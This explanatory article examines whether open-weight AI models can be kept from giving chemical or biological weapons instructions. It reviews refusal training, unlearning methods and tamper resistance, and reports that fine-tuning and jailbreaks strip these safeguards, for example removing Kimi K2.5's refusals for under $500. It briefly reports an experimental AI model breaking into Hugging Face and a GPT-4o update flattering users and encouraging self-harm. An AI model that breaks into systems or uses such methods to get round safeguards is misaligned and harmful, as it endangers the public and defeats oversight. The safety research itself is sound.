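# Whether open-weight AI models can be kept from giving weapons instructions

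## Open-weight models and the argument that they lack the knowledge

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. Examples include Meta's Llama, Alibaba's Qwen and R1 from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Some need a data centre, while others, such as Meta's Muse Glimmer, can run on a personal computer (Chan and Ortutay, 2026, *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk*). Seven of the ten most-used models in August 2026 on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, were Chinese-built and open-weight, according to a Mozilla report cited by Hall (September 2026, *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety*).

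The developer of an open-weight model cannot see what people do with their copies. AI developers and government institutes now treat AI-enabled biological or chemical terrorism as a credible concern, according to the Belfer Center's October 2026 paper *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*. A common reassurance is that a model could not give someone working instructions for a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, because the instructions were never in the training data and a model can only infer from what it learned in training. Whether that is right depends on how a language model acquires its knowledge.

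### Where a model's knowledge comes from

A language model is a large mathematical function that turns input text into output text. Its weights, or parameters, are the numbers that determine how it does so, and even a small model has billions of them. In training, the model predicts the next piece of a text, and an algorithm compares the prediction with the actual next piece and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. A model that has to complete many sentences about the capital of France ends up with weights that yield "Paris". The model acquires knowledge as a by-product of learning to predict text. Its weights contain no stored documents or index of facts, so a developer cannot simply look up a fact and delete it.

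The first and largest stage of this process is pretraining, in which the model learns to predict text from a corpus that developers gather mostly from the public internet. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, told TIME in January 2024 that a typical corpus held about 10 trillion tokens (words or fragments of words), which a person would need 170,000 years to read. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) explains that the corpus includes scientific papers, books and online discussions of biology, so a model learns the subject even if nobody sets out to teach it. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that models acquire most of their core knowledge during pretraining and that developers find it hard to remove afterwards.

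Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a smaller dataset. A developer uses it to make the model follow instructions or hold a conversation, and a hospital might use it to adapt a model to medical note-taking. Refusal training is a kind of fine-tuning that teaches a model to decline certain requests, but it doesn't remove what the model knows. Fine-tuning can also add knowledge, and anyone who has the weights can fine-tune the model.

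A model can use information in its prompt as well as what it learned in training, without any change to its weights. Information in the prompt is called knowledge in context. *Working with Local LLMs Offline*, an Indian Railways handbook for staff, describes the usual arrangement, in which a search program finds passages relevant to the user's question in a document collection and gives them to the model, which answers "much like an open-book exam". The collection can be a folder on the same laptop, and a user with an internet connection can attach a web search tool instead. Running a model locally therefore does little to limit what it can read.

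### What changes when the weights are public

The company behind a closed model keeps the weights on its own servers and gives users access through an app or a programming interface, so it sees their requests and can act on them. *Anthropic report* (Gounder, September 2026) described five cases, all found and blocked by Anthropic, in which scientists had asked its Claude chatbot for help with work that might have aided a biological weapons effort. Nobody could compile such a list for a model that people run on their own machines.

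Closed models also come with filters that screen inputs and outputs. A developer can ship the same filters with an open-weight model, but Casper and colleagues point out that the user can trivially switch them off. The user can also alter the model itself, either to remove its safeguards or to train it on a new subject.

When outside testers found in April 2025 that an update of OpenAI's GPT-4o flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, OpenAI went back to the previous version. It cannot recall its open-weight model this way. That model is gpt-oss-120b, which Casper and colleagues put at more than 3 million downloads a month. Hosting sites can take a model down, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by more than 100 experts, treats this as a real barrier to casual misusers. But the report also states that motivated people can still get a copy once others have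 saved or rehosted one.

These same properties are why people want open weights. Researchers can study the model's internals, speakers of small languages can adapt it, and a firm can keep sensitive data on its own computers. Sometimes the lack of restrictions is also useful. Hall reports that after an experimental OpenAI model broke into the platform Hugging Face in the summer of 2026, the platform's staff used a Chinese open-weight model to analyse the attack because commercial American models had refused to look at some of the malicious code.

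Because anyone who holds a model's weights controls everything about it, the useful measure of a safeguard is its tamper resistance, meaning how much data, computation and skill it takes to undo. Casper and colleagues argue that enough fine-tuning on enough data will undo any safeguard, so a developer can only hope to make the work difficult. A model that lacks the dangerous knowledge is appealing because removing its refusals would not expose that knowledge. A user would first have to find the information and supply it.

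The lag between closed and open models also matters because it determines how long a new capability is available only in models that companies can monitor. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the lag at less than a year on prominent benchmarks. *The Open-Weight Problem*, an explainer for policy readers, puts it at roughly three months on average. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) judges that open-weight models already seem to match or surpass proprietary ones in some domains. These estimates differ considerably, but they all imply that a reassurance about today's open-weight models will soon be out of date unless it also covers the next ones.

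### Refusing, not knowing, and not being able to work it out

Keeping a model from giving instructions can mean training it to refuse or ensuring that it lacks the knowledge. Suppose a former employee of a bakery posted its secret ginger biscuit recipe on a forum, and the page ended up in a model's pretraining data. If the developer later trains the model to refuse requests for the recipe, the recipe is still in the weights. *The Open-Weight Problem* calls refusal training "behavioral, not epistemic". Anyone who has the weights can remove the refusal with further training.

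Suppose instead that the employee never posted anything, or that the developer found the forum page and removed it from the corpus before pretraining, which is data filtering. The developer might also have changed the finished model so that it lost the recipe, which is the aim of unlearning, though many unlearning methods suppress knowledge rather than erase it. If the model truly lacks the recipe, stripping out its refusals will not reveal it. *Deep Ignorance*, EleutherAI's 2025 study of data filtering, starts from the intuition that a model with no knowledge of how to make a bomb is unlikely to be much help with one, even if it never refuses.

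A model that was not trained on the recipe for a particular ginger biscuit may still be able to work it out. The packet lists the ingredients in order of weight, hundreds of published recipes for ginger biscuits give the usual proportions, and customers describe the texture in reviews. A good baker could combine all this into a biscuit that few people would tell from the original, and perhaps a capable model could too. Whether it can depends on how well it combines what it has, which an inventory of the training corpus will not show. The baker also does not need the original recipe, because any recipe that works will do. Keeping one document out of the corpus therefore guarantees less than it first appears to.

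### The argument, premise by premise

The reassurance about weapons does not lean on refusals at all. It holds that the model does not know and cannot work it out. In its strongest form it goes like this:

1. Working step-by-step instructions were not in the training data.
2. A model can state only what its training taught it, or what follows closely from that.
3. A locally run model has nothing else to draw on.
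4. So it cannot give working guidance.
5. This stays true as models improve.

The argument has several points in its favor. The words "working" and "step-by-step" limit its claim to complete and correct procedures, so it is consistent with a model reciting textbook background, history and general principles. A model that passes a chemistry exam is therefore not a counterexample. Premise 2 leaves room for some inference, as any sensible version must, since models answer questions whose exact wording was not in their training data. A defender of premise 3 can reply to the point about prompts that a person who already had the instructions to paste in would not need the model.

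If premises 1 to 3 hold, the conclusion in 4 follows. Premise 5 is a forecast, and the earlier premises support it only if "follows closely" means the same thing for a strong model as for a weak one. That seems doubtful, because a step that is easy for a professional baker can be hard for a novice.

Outsiders can seldom check premise 1. Hall and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* both note that developers of open-weight models usually publish the weights without the training data. Even the developers have not read all of a training set of 10 trillion tokens. For most models, the claim that the instructions were absent from the training data is an inference from how the model answers, or from the belief that such instructions are not on the public internet.

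LeCun made the best-known public statement close to this argument in the same interview with TIME. Asked whether open models could fall into the wrong hands, he said a RAND Corporation study showed that the systems of the day did not make it easier to come up with bioweapon recipes. He said this was because such systems "can't invent new things" and would "regurgitate approximately whatever they were trained on from public data". He added that people can get that information from Google.

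That is a blunt form of premise 2. LeCun said that whatever the model has, everyone else has too. He did not make the claim in premise 1, that the information was missing from the corpus. His claim is about marginal risk, the risk a release adds to what existing models, books and search engines already make possible. The two premises are hard to hold together. If working instructions are easy to find online, they were probably in a corpus scraped from the same internet, so premise 1 is probably false. If they are hard to find, a model that could assemble them would give its user something that Google does not. People who defend open weights sometimes shift from one premise to the other, and evidence against one is not necessarily evidence against the other.

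LeCun did not accept premise 5 either. "Future systems are a different story", he said, and he argued that in the race to build them, well-meaning people stay ahead by making progress fast. He left Meta at the end of 2025 and still defends openness. In Paris in June 2026 he said "Safety yes, blocking the spread of knowledge no", according to TechCentral.ie's *LeCun blasts Fable and Mythos bans* (2026).

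In 2024 the NTIA, the US federal agency that advises the president on telecommunications policy, took a similar view. It judged in *Public Safety* that no model at the time, open or closed, offered uplift on these weapons relative to open sources on the internet. Uplift is how much better people do at a task with a model than with the resources they would otherwise use. The agency did not extend this judgement to future models, and it said that those that reason much better over many steps might pose a risk by synthesising information. This casts doubt on premise 2 as well as premise 5.

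Researchers have defended a narrower version of the argument, for models whose developers deliberately make premise 1 true. Stephen Casper of the UK AI Security Institute, a co-author of *Deep Ignorance*, said in a University of Oxford announcement that the model trained on filtered data "had no basis for acquiring dangerous capabilities", even after further training attempts. Some developers have used filtering to justify an open release, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026). This claim is more careful than the everyday one because the developer has filtered the training data and the result can be tested. It does not apply to a model whose developer only assumes that the data was clean. The full five-step argument has no single well-known author. People commonly make it about local models, and they often leave premise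 5 unstated.

### Why most of the evidence concerns biology

Governments group chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons under the abbreviation CBRN. Chemical weapons injure through toxic substances, and biological weapons through disease-causing organisms or toxins. Radiological weapons scatter radioactive material, and nuclear weapons release energy from a nuclear reaction. The four have little in common as technical problems, and NTIA urged researchers to assess each separately. Biology has had most of the attention. By Anthropic's count, every safety framework that frontier AI companies had published by July 2025 mentioned biological risk. Less work has gone into chemical evaluations than biological ones.

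Anthropic gives two reasons for its own emphasis. A virus can spread far beyond where someone releases it, so the worst case is unusually bad. Some material barriers have also been falling, as DNA synthesis gets cheaper and standard laboratory kits become easier to buy, which makes knowledge a larger share of the remaining barrier. Part of that knowledge is tacit, meaning practical skill that is hard to write down and usually learned by doing. How much of that skill a model can supply is a separate dispute from whether it can produce a correct text.

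Even in biology, almost nobody tests dangerous capabilities directly. Doing so, or publishing the results, might break national security law or the treaties that ban these weapons, and might give useful information to someone who would misuse it. Some researchers instead give people harmless laboratory tasks that resemble the dangerous ones. Others use a proxy benchmark, a test of harmless knowledge that tends to accompany dangerous knowledge. Work on open-weight models most often uses WMDP-Bio, a set of about 1,200 multiple-choice questions on what a person would need to know before attempting dangerous work. A score near chance is decent evidence that a model is ignorant of the whole area. A high score is weaker evidence that a model is dangerous, since it can know the background and still be unable to give a working procedure.

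Also, only some results from biology apply to the other weapon types. Premises 2 and 3 are about language models in general, so an experiment that shows a model reasoning beyond its training data, or using a document in its prompt, is relevant to every weapon type. Premise 1 is about what written information is publicly available, which has to be checked separately for each field.

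## Refusing to answer and removing knowledge after training

Developers mostly rely on refusal training to keep a model from helping with weapons. They show the model examples of requests it should decline, or have people rate alternative answers, and adjust the weights until a refusal becomes the most likely reply to those requests. This process does not train the model to forget what it learned in pretraining.

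### What refusal training leaves in place

Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023), in *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, studied what fine-tuning does inside a model. They worked mostly with small models whose abilities they had chosen, so they could check whether an ability was still there after fine-tuning. One model could count how often a certain letter appeared in a string, and they fine-tuned it to count a different letter. In some of the fine-tuning data, the two counts always differed by the same amount, so the model could get all of those examples right by still counting the original letter and adding a constant.

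Jain and colleagues found that fine-tuning mostly added a thin layer of this kind, which they call a "wrapper", over abilities that had hardly changed. When an ability seemed to be gone, a little more training on data that required it brought it back. They saw the same pattern in language models trained on simple children's stories. These are toy models, so the result on its own is only a hypothesis about large ones.

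Tests on real open-weight models fit the hypothesis well. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested nine kinds of tampering on 21 open-weight models of up to 8 billion parameters, five of which had extra defences. It scored answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1 for how fully, specifically and convincingly the model complied. An attack counted only if the model kept at least 90% of its original score on a test of general knowledge and reasoning. For every model, at least one attack produced a score above 0.74. Early runs on two larger models, with 32 and 70 billion parameters, gave similar results.

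The 90% condition matters because some attacks badly damage the model. Without it, one model scored high for compliance but fell from 59% to 18% on the general test. Such a model will agree to almost any request but be of little use. With the condition in place, the tampered models had lost their refusals but kept nearly all of their ability, as one would expect if refusal is a wrapper around what the model can do.

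### The safeguards of GLM-5.2

In June 2026 the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2, probably the most capable open-weight model at the time. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) ran the downloaded model on its own servers and gave it a private set of sensitive biology questions. According to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the model answered more often and in more detail than the US models CAISI tested, but less often than the other Chinese models. Publicly known jailbreaks, prompts written to get round refusals, often made its answers less detailed.

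The results on cyberattacks suggest that the refusals depend heavily on how a user words a request. GLM-5.2 refused most requests that stated a malicious purpose, but none of ten tasks that asked it to develop working software exploits without using openly malicious language.

CAISI's biology test scores compliance and detail but not accuracy, so a long, confident wrong answer counts against a model as much as a correct one. The US models also ran with the filters their developers use in the public versions, while GLM-5.2 ran with none, as it would on a user's own machine. Part of the gap may come from these filters rather than from better refusal training, but the test is still a fair comparison of what users would encounter with each model.

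CAISI describes its results as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model. It tested the safeguards only with prompts, and it warns that anyone who hosts an open-weight model can get around them, however well they resist prompts. Z.ai published no safeguard results of its own. *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, a 2025 paper, found nothing in public disclosures to suggest that open-weight developers thoroughly test what their models can do once the safeguards are removed.

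### Unlearning by disrupting internal representations

If refusal training is easy to undo and leaves dangerous knowledge intact, the obvious remedy is to remove the knowledge. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) proposed this for closed models. A company would make a model unlearn the dangerous material before giving the public access, and could keep an unrestricted version for approved researchers. The paper presented unlearning as one part of a larger solution. Unlearning has to be much more robust for open-weight models, because an attacker can retrain them.

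Their method works on the model's internal representations, or activations, which are long lists of numbers that each layer computes and passes to the next as the model processes a text. The model's knowledge of a subject affects these numbers. The aim is to disturb them when the text is about a dangerous subject and leave them unchanged otherwise.

The developer first collects a "forget" set, made up of specialist biology papers, and a "retain" set of ordinary text from Wikipedia. The method then compares the original model's activations when a prompt calls it a novice in a topic with those when a prompt calls it an expert. The difference gives a direction that stands for not knowing the topic. Finally, it trains a copy of the model to minimise a loss with two parts:

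total loss = forget loss + α × retain loss

The forget loss is the squared distance between the copy's activations on the forget set and the original's activations after they are shifted in the novice direction. The retain loss is the squared distance between the two models' activations on the retain set, and α sets how much the retain loss counts. Later papers mostly test a version called RMU, which pushes the activations in a random direction instead. *Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning* (2025) points out that the resulting weight changes are not interpretable, so a developer cannot inspect them to see what the model has lost.

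On WMDP-Bio, the multiple-choice biology test, the method lowered the score of the model Zephyr-7B from 65.5% to 29.3%; guessing would give 25%. The model's general knowledge score fell only from 58.5% to 57.0%. Scores also dropped on 122 questions that Li and colleagues had withheld from the public test as too sensitive.

The method was less precise within biology, where the model also lost much of its knowledge of introductory virology. *Feature-Selective Representation Misdirection for Machine Unlearning* (2025) criticises RMU for disturbing activations indiscriminately, even though harmful and harmless knowledge overlap inside the model. Li and colleagues did not try to unlearn chemistry, because they were unsure the benefit would outweigh the damage to general ability.

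Li and colleagues also tested whether the knowledge was merely hidden. Simple classifiers trained to read the right answers from the model's activations did only slightly better than chance. An automated jailbreak that soon worked on the original version of a larger model produced gibberish on the unlearned version. They concluded that the method did more than superficially mask the knowledge. But neither test involved retraining the model, which is the attack that matters most for open weights.

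### Circuit breaking

Some of the same researchers then extended the idea from a body of knowledge to harmful output in general. Refusal training teaches a model to refuse, but the model can still give a harmful answer if a prompt gets past the refusal. In *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024) tried to make a model unable to complete a harmful answer, whatever the prompt, by blocking the internal process that produces it.

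It also uses two sets of text, one of harmful answers and the other of ordinary conversations and examples of proper refusals. On the harmful answers, training lowers the cosine similarity between the model's activations and those of the original model. Cosine similarity is 1 when two lists of numbers point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles, and training stops lowering it at 0. On the other set, training keeps the activations close to the original ones. A model that begins to write something harmful then loses the internal state it needs to continue, and the answer breaks down.

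Zou and colleagues tested the method on Llama-3-8B with plain harmful requests and nine kinds of attack. The average compliance rate fell from 38.1% to 3.8%, while the model's conversation score fell from 8.05 to 8.00 out of 10. Some of the attacks interfered with the model's activations directly, which is a harsher test than prompting, but none retrained the model.

### Training against simulated tampering

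*Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues, 2024) introduces Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR), a method meant to produce a safeguard that survives hundreds of steps of hostile fine-tuning. Each step adjusts the weights once, using a small batch of examples.

The first phase gives the model an ordinary safeguard, which does not have to be durable. In the second phase, the training program simulates an attacker who fine-tunes the model for 64 steps. The program measures how well the attacked version predicts dangerous text, then adjusts the original model's weights so that the same attack would be less effective. A second term in the loss preserves performance on harmless text. The program repeats this process 750 times with varying attacks.

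The choice of what to measure was crucial. When Tamirisa and colleagues trained the model to make the attacker's prediction error as large as possible, the error rose sharply for the first few steps of an attack, but then the attacker recovered. Training for maximum uncertainty in the attacked model's predictions worked better, and eventually held the attacker back for the whole simulated run.

After each of 26 fine-tuning attacks, the model scored an average of 35.2% on the biology test with TAR, compared with 64.9% with RMU and 70.5% with no defence. On the chemistry questions, it scored 27.1% with TAR and 47.8% with no defence. TAR also lowered the model's general knowledge score from 67.3% to 54.7% in the biology experiment, and some types of fine-tuning still overcame it. Tamirisa and colleagues say their results show that progress is possible on tamper resistance, which some researchers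 had thought intractable.

### How long the safeguards last

A small amount of further training undoes most of these safeguards. In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) compared eight unlearning methods on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, using five attacks that work through prompts and six that alter the weights or activations. The table gives their results for the three approaches described above. The first three numeric columns are scores on the biology test.

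| Version of the model | No attack | Strongest prompt attack | Strongest tampering attack | Conversation score (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 70% | 75% | 71% | 7.8 |
| RMU | 26% | 34% | 57% | 6.8 |
| Circuit breaking | 26% | 28% | 66% | 7.6 |
| TAR | 28% | 29% | 36% | 1.2 |

Before any attack, circuit breaking did best on Che and colleagues' overall measure, which rewards a low biology score and little damage to other abilities. Tampering then undid nearly all of its effect. Che and colleagues found that 16 steps of fine-tuning were enough to undo the leading unlearning methods. TAR was the exception on the biology test, but the TAR model often had trouble writing fluently, so it is weak evidence that a developer can have both safety and usefulness.

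Later tests also cast doubt on TAR's durability. In *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026) retrained models protected by earlier methods while varying the attacker's settings. TAR held in one of five settings. In the other four, the biology score passed 60% in fewer than 130 steps on average. A defence that looks strong against its designers' chosen attacks can be much weaker against other people's. Hossain and colleagues cite a review that found this pattern across the field, with papers often reporting resistance to thousands of steps and outside testers finding that the best methods withstand only several hundred.

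The speed at which the biology score recovers after retraining on biology papers suggests that unlearning had left knowledge in the model. This is not conclusive, because the papers could have taught the model the biology. EleutherAI provided better evidence by continuing to train a circuit-broken model on ordinary Wikipedia text. The model's biology score soon recovered, whereas models that had never seen the filtered material showed no such recovery. Wikipedia text on unrelated subjects could hardly have taught the model the missing answers, so most of the knowledge must still have been there.

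The survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) reports a similar conclusion from another study, which judged existing unlearning methods about as robust as ordinary safety fine-tuning. Both mainly obscure knowledge, so a benchmark score near chance after unlearning may only show that the model isn't using knowledge it still has. A tester would have to try retraining the model to find out.

This is why much of the debate has moved to models that never learned the material. A developer who uses unlearning to remove a subject can't claim this of the model, because the material was in its training data. EleutherAI turned to filtering training data because safeguards added after pretraining had rarely lasted more than a few dozen steps of hostile fine-tuning.

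### Improvements in 2026

Researchers have had some success improving the methods applied after training. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026) added a new form of protection to an existing unlearning method, then retrained the model on 60 examples of the forgotten material. The retrained model answered 36% of the biology questions correctly, compared with 63% when only the older method was used. The difference is large, but retraining on 60 examples is a small attack.

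*Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) compared an unlearning method with and without the paper's proposed improvement, at points where both versions had removed the knowledge equally well. Less of the knowledge came back with the improvement. Matching the starting points makes the comparison fairer, since otherwise a method can seem more durable only because it removed less to begin with.

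SpecDef, a method from Rosati and colleagues, instead tries to make the model very hard to train at all. Training moves the weights in small steps, and the largest step that won't damage the model depends on how sharply the loss curves around the current weights. SpecDef rescales parts of the model to make this curvature extreme, and adds compensating changes to keep the model's answers the same. Steps of the usual size then overshoot and ruin the model, and if the steps are small enough to avoid this, it learns almost nothing. With strong enough rescaling, SpecDef stopped ordinary fine-tuning that had defeated every earlier method in the paper's comparison.

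Rosati and colleagues also proved that an attacker who understands their defence can restore normal training with modest effort, and that the same is true of a broad class of methods that work by slowing training down. They conclude that lasting protection will need some other principle. SpecDef also obstructs harmless fine-tuning as well as harmful fine-tuning, so a hospital that wanted to adapt the model would face the same obstacle as an attacker, even though allowing such adaptation is one of the main reasons for releasing weights.

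In the broadest test of the year, Hossain and colleagues applied seven defences to each of three models and attacked the resulting models. No defence held against the full-strength attack. Most made little difference, and some damaged the model badly without making it much safer. The defences did better when the researchers weakened the attack and tuned two of the defences against it. One defence cut the harmfulness score from 0.56 to 0.07 on one model, but only from 0.56 to 0.41 on another.

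### Casual misuse and other layers

Defenders of these methods can reply that a safeguard may be worth having even if an expert can defeat it. Rosati and colleagues distinguish accidental misuse from attacks by motivated people, and recommend slowing down training as a guard against accidental misuse. Hossain and colleagues found that fine-tuning on harmless data also weakens refusals, so a firm that adapts a model for its own work can unintentionally make it less safe. Many people will also never retrain a model, and RMU and circuit breaking held up well against users who only type prompts in the comparison by Che and colleagues.

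The strength of this reply depends on who does the tampering. The ready-made models that Che and colleagues tested included a version of Llama 3 that someone had tuned to comply even with harmful requests. Casual users who find such a version can download it and use it without the skill to make one themselves. A safeguard that takes an expert an afternoon to remove therefore protects against casual misuse only while altered copies are hard to find.

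The case for combining these methods with others is stronger. Filtering alone cannot stop a model from using dangerous information placed in the prompt, but adding circuit breaking made this harder for EleutherAI's filtered models. The combination still failed when the attacker both retrained the model and put the information in the prompt.

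## What open models already know about dangerous subjects

Premise 1 of the reassurance is that the training data did not contain working step-by-step instructions. Even developers who filter their corpora often don't filter for such instructions. In November 2026 the American company Reflection released Beam, an open-weight model trained on 23.8 trillion tokens. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes automated filters for duplicates, personal data and not-safe-for-work material, but leaves filters for particular kinds of harm to future models. Reflection also took special care to keep scientific text in the corpus. Whether premise 1 is true of a model like this depends on what counts as instructions.

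### A recipe and its parts

The information in a single start-to-finish weapon recipe can also be scattered across many documents written with no weapon in mind. Methods sections in research papers describe procedures for other specialists, usually in condensed form. Patents must explain an invention well enough for someone skilled in the field to reproduce it. Textbooks explain why a process works, and laboratory manuals cover routine techniques and common mistakes.

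Ordinary training corpora contain a lot of technical material relevant to dangerous subjects. The Pile, which EleutherAI published in 2020, includes full-text bimedical papers, the background sections of US patents and a large collection of books. Newer corpora probably contain similar material, since a model could hardly pass science exams without training on it.

Some of the public literature goes well beyond general technique. For a trial with human participants, Reflection picked a dangerous virus that scientists had already reconstructed and described in published papers, so the task would not require new research. Such papers are written for experts and may be of little use to a novice, but a scientific corpus contains papers like them.

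A model can also assemble a procedure from parts. In April 2026 three biologists from SecureBio, an American organisation that tests what AI models can do in biology, spent about 22 hours in conversation with pre-release versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The model drew on several papers to put together complex step-by-step procedures for growing specialised cells from stem cells, with troubleshooting tips and notes on where the papers differed. It also misread some publications and repeated its wrong conclusions until the biologists pointed out the error. GPT-5.5 is a closed model and stem-cell work is harmless, but the model assembled a laboratory procedure in the same way that the baker in the biscuit example assembled a recipe.

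Premise 1 is therefore plausible for complete and correct weapons procedures, but probably false for most of the information that goes into them. Outsiders can rarely search the training corpus, so they test the model instead.

### Multiple-choice tests

WMDP, the proxy benchmark used for most of the unlearning results, has 1,273 four-option questions on biology and 408 on chemistry. Always picking the longest option scores 46% on the biology set, so a model could score in the forties while knowing almost no biology.

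Open models do much better than that. Even the unprotected Llama 3 in Che and colleagues' comparison got 70% on the biology questions. Reflection gave the chemistry questions to Beam and twelve other open-weight models, and the scores ranged from 58.6% to 78.2%. These scores may be underestimates, because Reflection only compared the probability each model assigned to the letters A to D, without letting it reason before answering.

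Beam scored 62.4%. Partly on this basis, Reflection concludes that Beam's chemical knowledge "remains at the level of general, publicly available science". The test can't support that conclusion. It contains no sensitive questions, so knowledge of sensitive material would not raise a model's score.

Ho and Berg (2025), in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, examined the biological tests of eight AI companies for the research group Epoch AI. They found that most of the published multiple-choice tests were saturated, including WMDP and LAB-Bench, a set of questions on everyday research skills. Models scored so close to the maximum on these tests that the results could no longer distinguish between strong models. In one part of LAB-Bench, the model has to find an error that the test writers inserted into a published protocol. Ho and Berg point out that a real attacker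 could look up the correct version.

They call high scores on such tests highly ambiguous. In June 2025, they also found no public information on whether Alibaba, DeepSeek or Mistral, which all release open-weight models, had tested for biological risk. Reflection's report is much more thorough.

### Tests of practical laboratory knowledge

Ho and Berg consider the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) substantially more informative. SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety developed it with 57 expert virologists, according to AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills*. Each of its 322 questions describes a problem in a virology laboratory and asks which of several statements about it are correct. The question writers wanted questions that nobody could answer by searching the internet, and many depend on tacit knowledge. They chose methods with both peaceful and harmful uses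 and left out overtly hazardous material.

The scoring is strict. A model gets credit for a question only if it selects every correct statement and no incorrect one:

accuracy = questions with exactly the right set of statements ÷ all questions

In the version that Reflection used, each question has four to ten statements. Guessing at random on each statement would give the right set one time in 16 with four statements and one time in 1,024 with ten. This helps explain the low expert baseline, an average of 22.1% for virologists with internet access answering questions in their own specialities. That score would be below chance on WMDP but is well above chance here.

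Models have already passed this baseline. OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8% in 2025 and outscored 94% of the virologists on the questions the virologists had answered, according to *AIs are expert level at many virology skills*. A year later, a pre-release version of GPT-5.5 scored 52.0%, higher than any of the experts and any other model SecureBio had tested, open or closed.

SecureBio has since built three related tests. The Human Pathogen Capabilities Test (HPCT) covers laboratory work with pathogens that a panel of experts judged especially open to misuse. The Molecular Biology Capabilities Test (MBCT) covers routine techniques, and World Class Biology (WCB) requires written answers on topics that only a handful of experts know. SecureBio's *2025 in Review* describes the tests as non-public, so the questions are less likely to have appeared in models' training data.

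Reflection ran all four on its thirteen open-weight models. The table gives the best open score on each, along with SecureBio's results for GPT-5.5.

| Test | Expert reference | Best open-weight model | GPT-5.5 (pre-release) |
|---|---|---|---|
| VCT, questions without images | 21.1% | 56.4% (GLM-5.2) | 52.0% on the full test, with images |
| HPCT | 31% | 61.0% (Beam) | 64.7% |
| MBCT | 33% | 59.3% (Kimi K3) | 56.2% |
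| WCB | 14% | 47.9% (Kimi K3) | 53.2% |

The two VCT scores are not comparable, because the open models did not have to interpret images. On the other tests, a difference of a few points between the last two columns means little, since two organisations ran the tests separately. The gap between models and experts is far larger. On the pathogen test, all thirteen open models beat the expert reference, and the weakest scored 48.3%. The experts mostly answered only questions in their own fields, while the models answered every question.

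These scores show that open models have a lot of practical knowledge about dangerous pathogens, though not that any model has seen a weapons recipe. That knowledge is a problem for the reassurance however the models got it. If the answers were in the training data, the data contained more of the practical detail than the test writers could find online. If they were not, the models worked them out, which casts doubt on premise 2.

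The VCT measures only single exchanges, as Cai (2025) points out in *The State and the Science of AI-Bio Evals*. A model that can identify why one step failed may still be unable to plan a whole procedure, or to detect partway through that an earlier answer was wrong. There is much less evidence outside biology. WMDP is the only test of chemistry knowledge in the *Beam Model Technical Report*, and Reflection's list of severe risks does not include radiological or nuclear weapons.

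SecureBio now puts all its scores on a public dashboard, which covers nine companies and more than three years of models. In its announcement of the dashboard, SecureBio highlighted that leading models have passed the human-expert baselines and that their scores are still rising.

### Tests that give the model tools

Newer tests have a model carry out a task, using code and sometimes a web search. *ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) gave eight models three such tasks. The models had to program a laboratory robot to join pieces of DNA, design pieces that would join into a given sequence, and disguise a sequence so that it would pass the checks DNA suppliers run on their orders. For comparison, biologists with a doctorate or similar experience, who had up to five hours per task and no AI help, averaged between 20% and 33%.

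Every model that attempted the tasks beat the median biologist. Two of the eight models, Kimi K2.5 and Qwen3.5, were open-weight, and neither refused often. Three of the closed models refused the third task on every attempt.

The models did best on the robot and design tasks, for which the methods are in the published literature, and worst on disguising a sequence, for which no published protocol exists. Liu and colleagues conclude that models are strong on established methods but weaker at conceptual leaps. This gives premise 2 some support, because the models' performance did depend on what people had written down. The support is limited, because the models that attempted the unpublished task still did better than most of the experts.

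Liu and colleagues also checked whether a correct-looking procedure would work. They gave OpenAI's o4-mini-high a supplier's instructions for a standard DNA assembly kit, and it wrote programs for a laboratory robot. After it corrected errors that the robot's software reported, the programs assembled harmless DNA in all three experiments.

Reflection's later results show how quickly open models have learned to design DNA pieces with published methods. Three of the thirteen models it tested succeeded in every completed attempt, and eleven solved each of the ten problems at least once. Kimi K3 did best at disguising sequences, averaging 46.2%. Three AI models graded that task and nobody ordered or made any DNA, so the score doesn't show that the designs would work.

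### The evaluation of Kimi K2.5

A model's knowledge is more useful to an attacker if the model will share it. *An Independent Safety Evaluation of Kimi K2.5*, by researchers from several universities and AI safety programmes, found that this Chinese open-weight model had "similar dual-use capabilities" to two closed models, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, but refused far fewer requests related to weapons. Clark (2026) quotes the finding in *Import AI 454*, a newsletter by one of Anthropic's founders.

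One of the researchers then fine-tuned K2.5 to remove its remaining refusals. This took about ten hours and less than $500 of computing, and cut the refusal rate on a standard set of harmful requests from 100% to 5%. The altered model kept nearly all of its abilities and would give detailed instructions for making bombs and chemical weapons.

This finding is nearly a counterexample to the conclusion that a local model cannot give working guidance. However, the refusal rate, like CAISI's biology test, measures willingness to answer rather than accuracy, so the instructions may have been wrong. The finding does rule out the simpler claim that a model without the right training data would have nothing to say on the subject.

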